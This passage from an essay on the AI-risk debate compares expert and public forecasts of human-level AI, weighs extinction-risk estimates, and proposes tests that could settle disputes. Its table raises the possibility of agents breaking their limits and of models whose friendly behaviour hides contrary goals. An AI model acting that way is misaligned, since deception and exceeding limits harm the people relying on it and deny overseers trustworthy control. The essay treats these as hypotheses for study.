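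Forecasts of when AI will match people also vary. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI could outperform a highly skilled professional in every occupation that is mostly not physical. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050, while a group of people with excellent forecasting records said 2047. In July 2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were predicting the "first general AI system" for October 2032.

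Part of this gap comes from the definitions. An AI could pass Metaculus's tests, which include assembling a model car, and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work. The rest is real disagreement. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Company leaders tend to err in the other direction. *Why smart people make weak arguments* (Kumar, Themelis and colleagues) quotes Elon Musk as saying early in 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. Alexander, who is hardly a sceptic, wrote in his reply to Pinker that AI was still better than people at many things and worse at others. Musk's forecast will almost certainly fail, though he said only that it "might" happen.

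If you can't tell which experts to believe, you can weight each estimate by how likely you think it is to be right. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that the people who put the danger at zero are right, and a 10 per cent chance that Alexander's lower figure of 20 per cent is right. Your own estimate should then be 2 per cent, or about 160 million expected deaths. To get an estimate below one in a thousand, you would have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure that Alexander is wrong, and neither side's record justifies that much confidence.

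### Tests for both sides

Both sides could make their views easier to check by saying in advance what they expect. The table lists some possible tests that don't require waiting for a superintelligence.

| Disputed claim | If the advocates are right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | Improvements of the same size come faster, even when companies add few chips or staff | Each improvement takes more chips, money or people than the last |
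| Ability is general | New models overcome the weaknesses of old ones, including poor planning and judgement | Some weaknesses remain, especially where progress needs slow experiments |
| Training produces unpredictable motives | More capable agents break their limits more often in unfamiliar situations | Serious incidents per million tasks become rarer as companies fix faults |
| Friendly behaviour can hide bad motives | Researchers who study models' inner workings find goals that contradict how the models behave | Better tools find no such goals |

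The third test has to use the rate of incidents, because their number could rise just from people running more agents. The fourth test matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, since they don't accept good behaviour as evidence of good motives. If they also refused to accept reassuring results from inside the models, the charge that nothing could refute them would be fair.

Pinker suggested in his first letter that people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on who wins over an audience. Someone who bets on extinction could not collect after winning, so in a 2017 bet the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.
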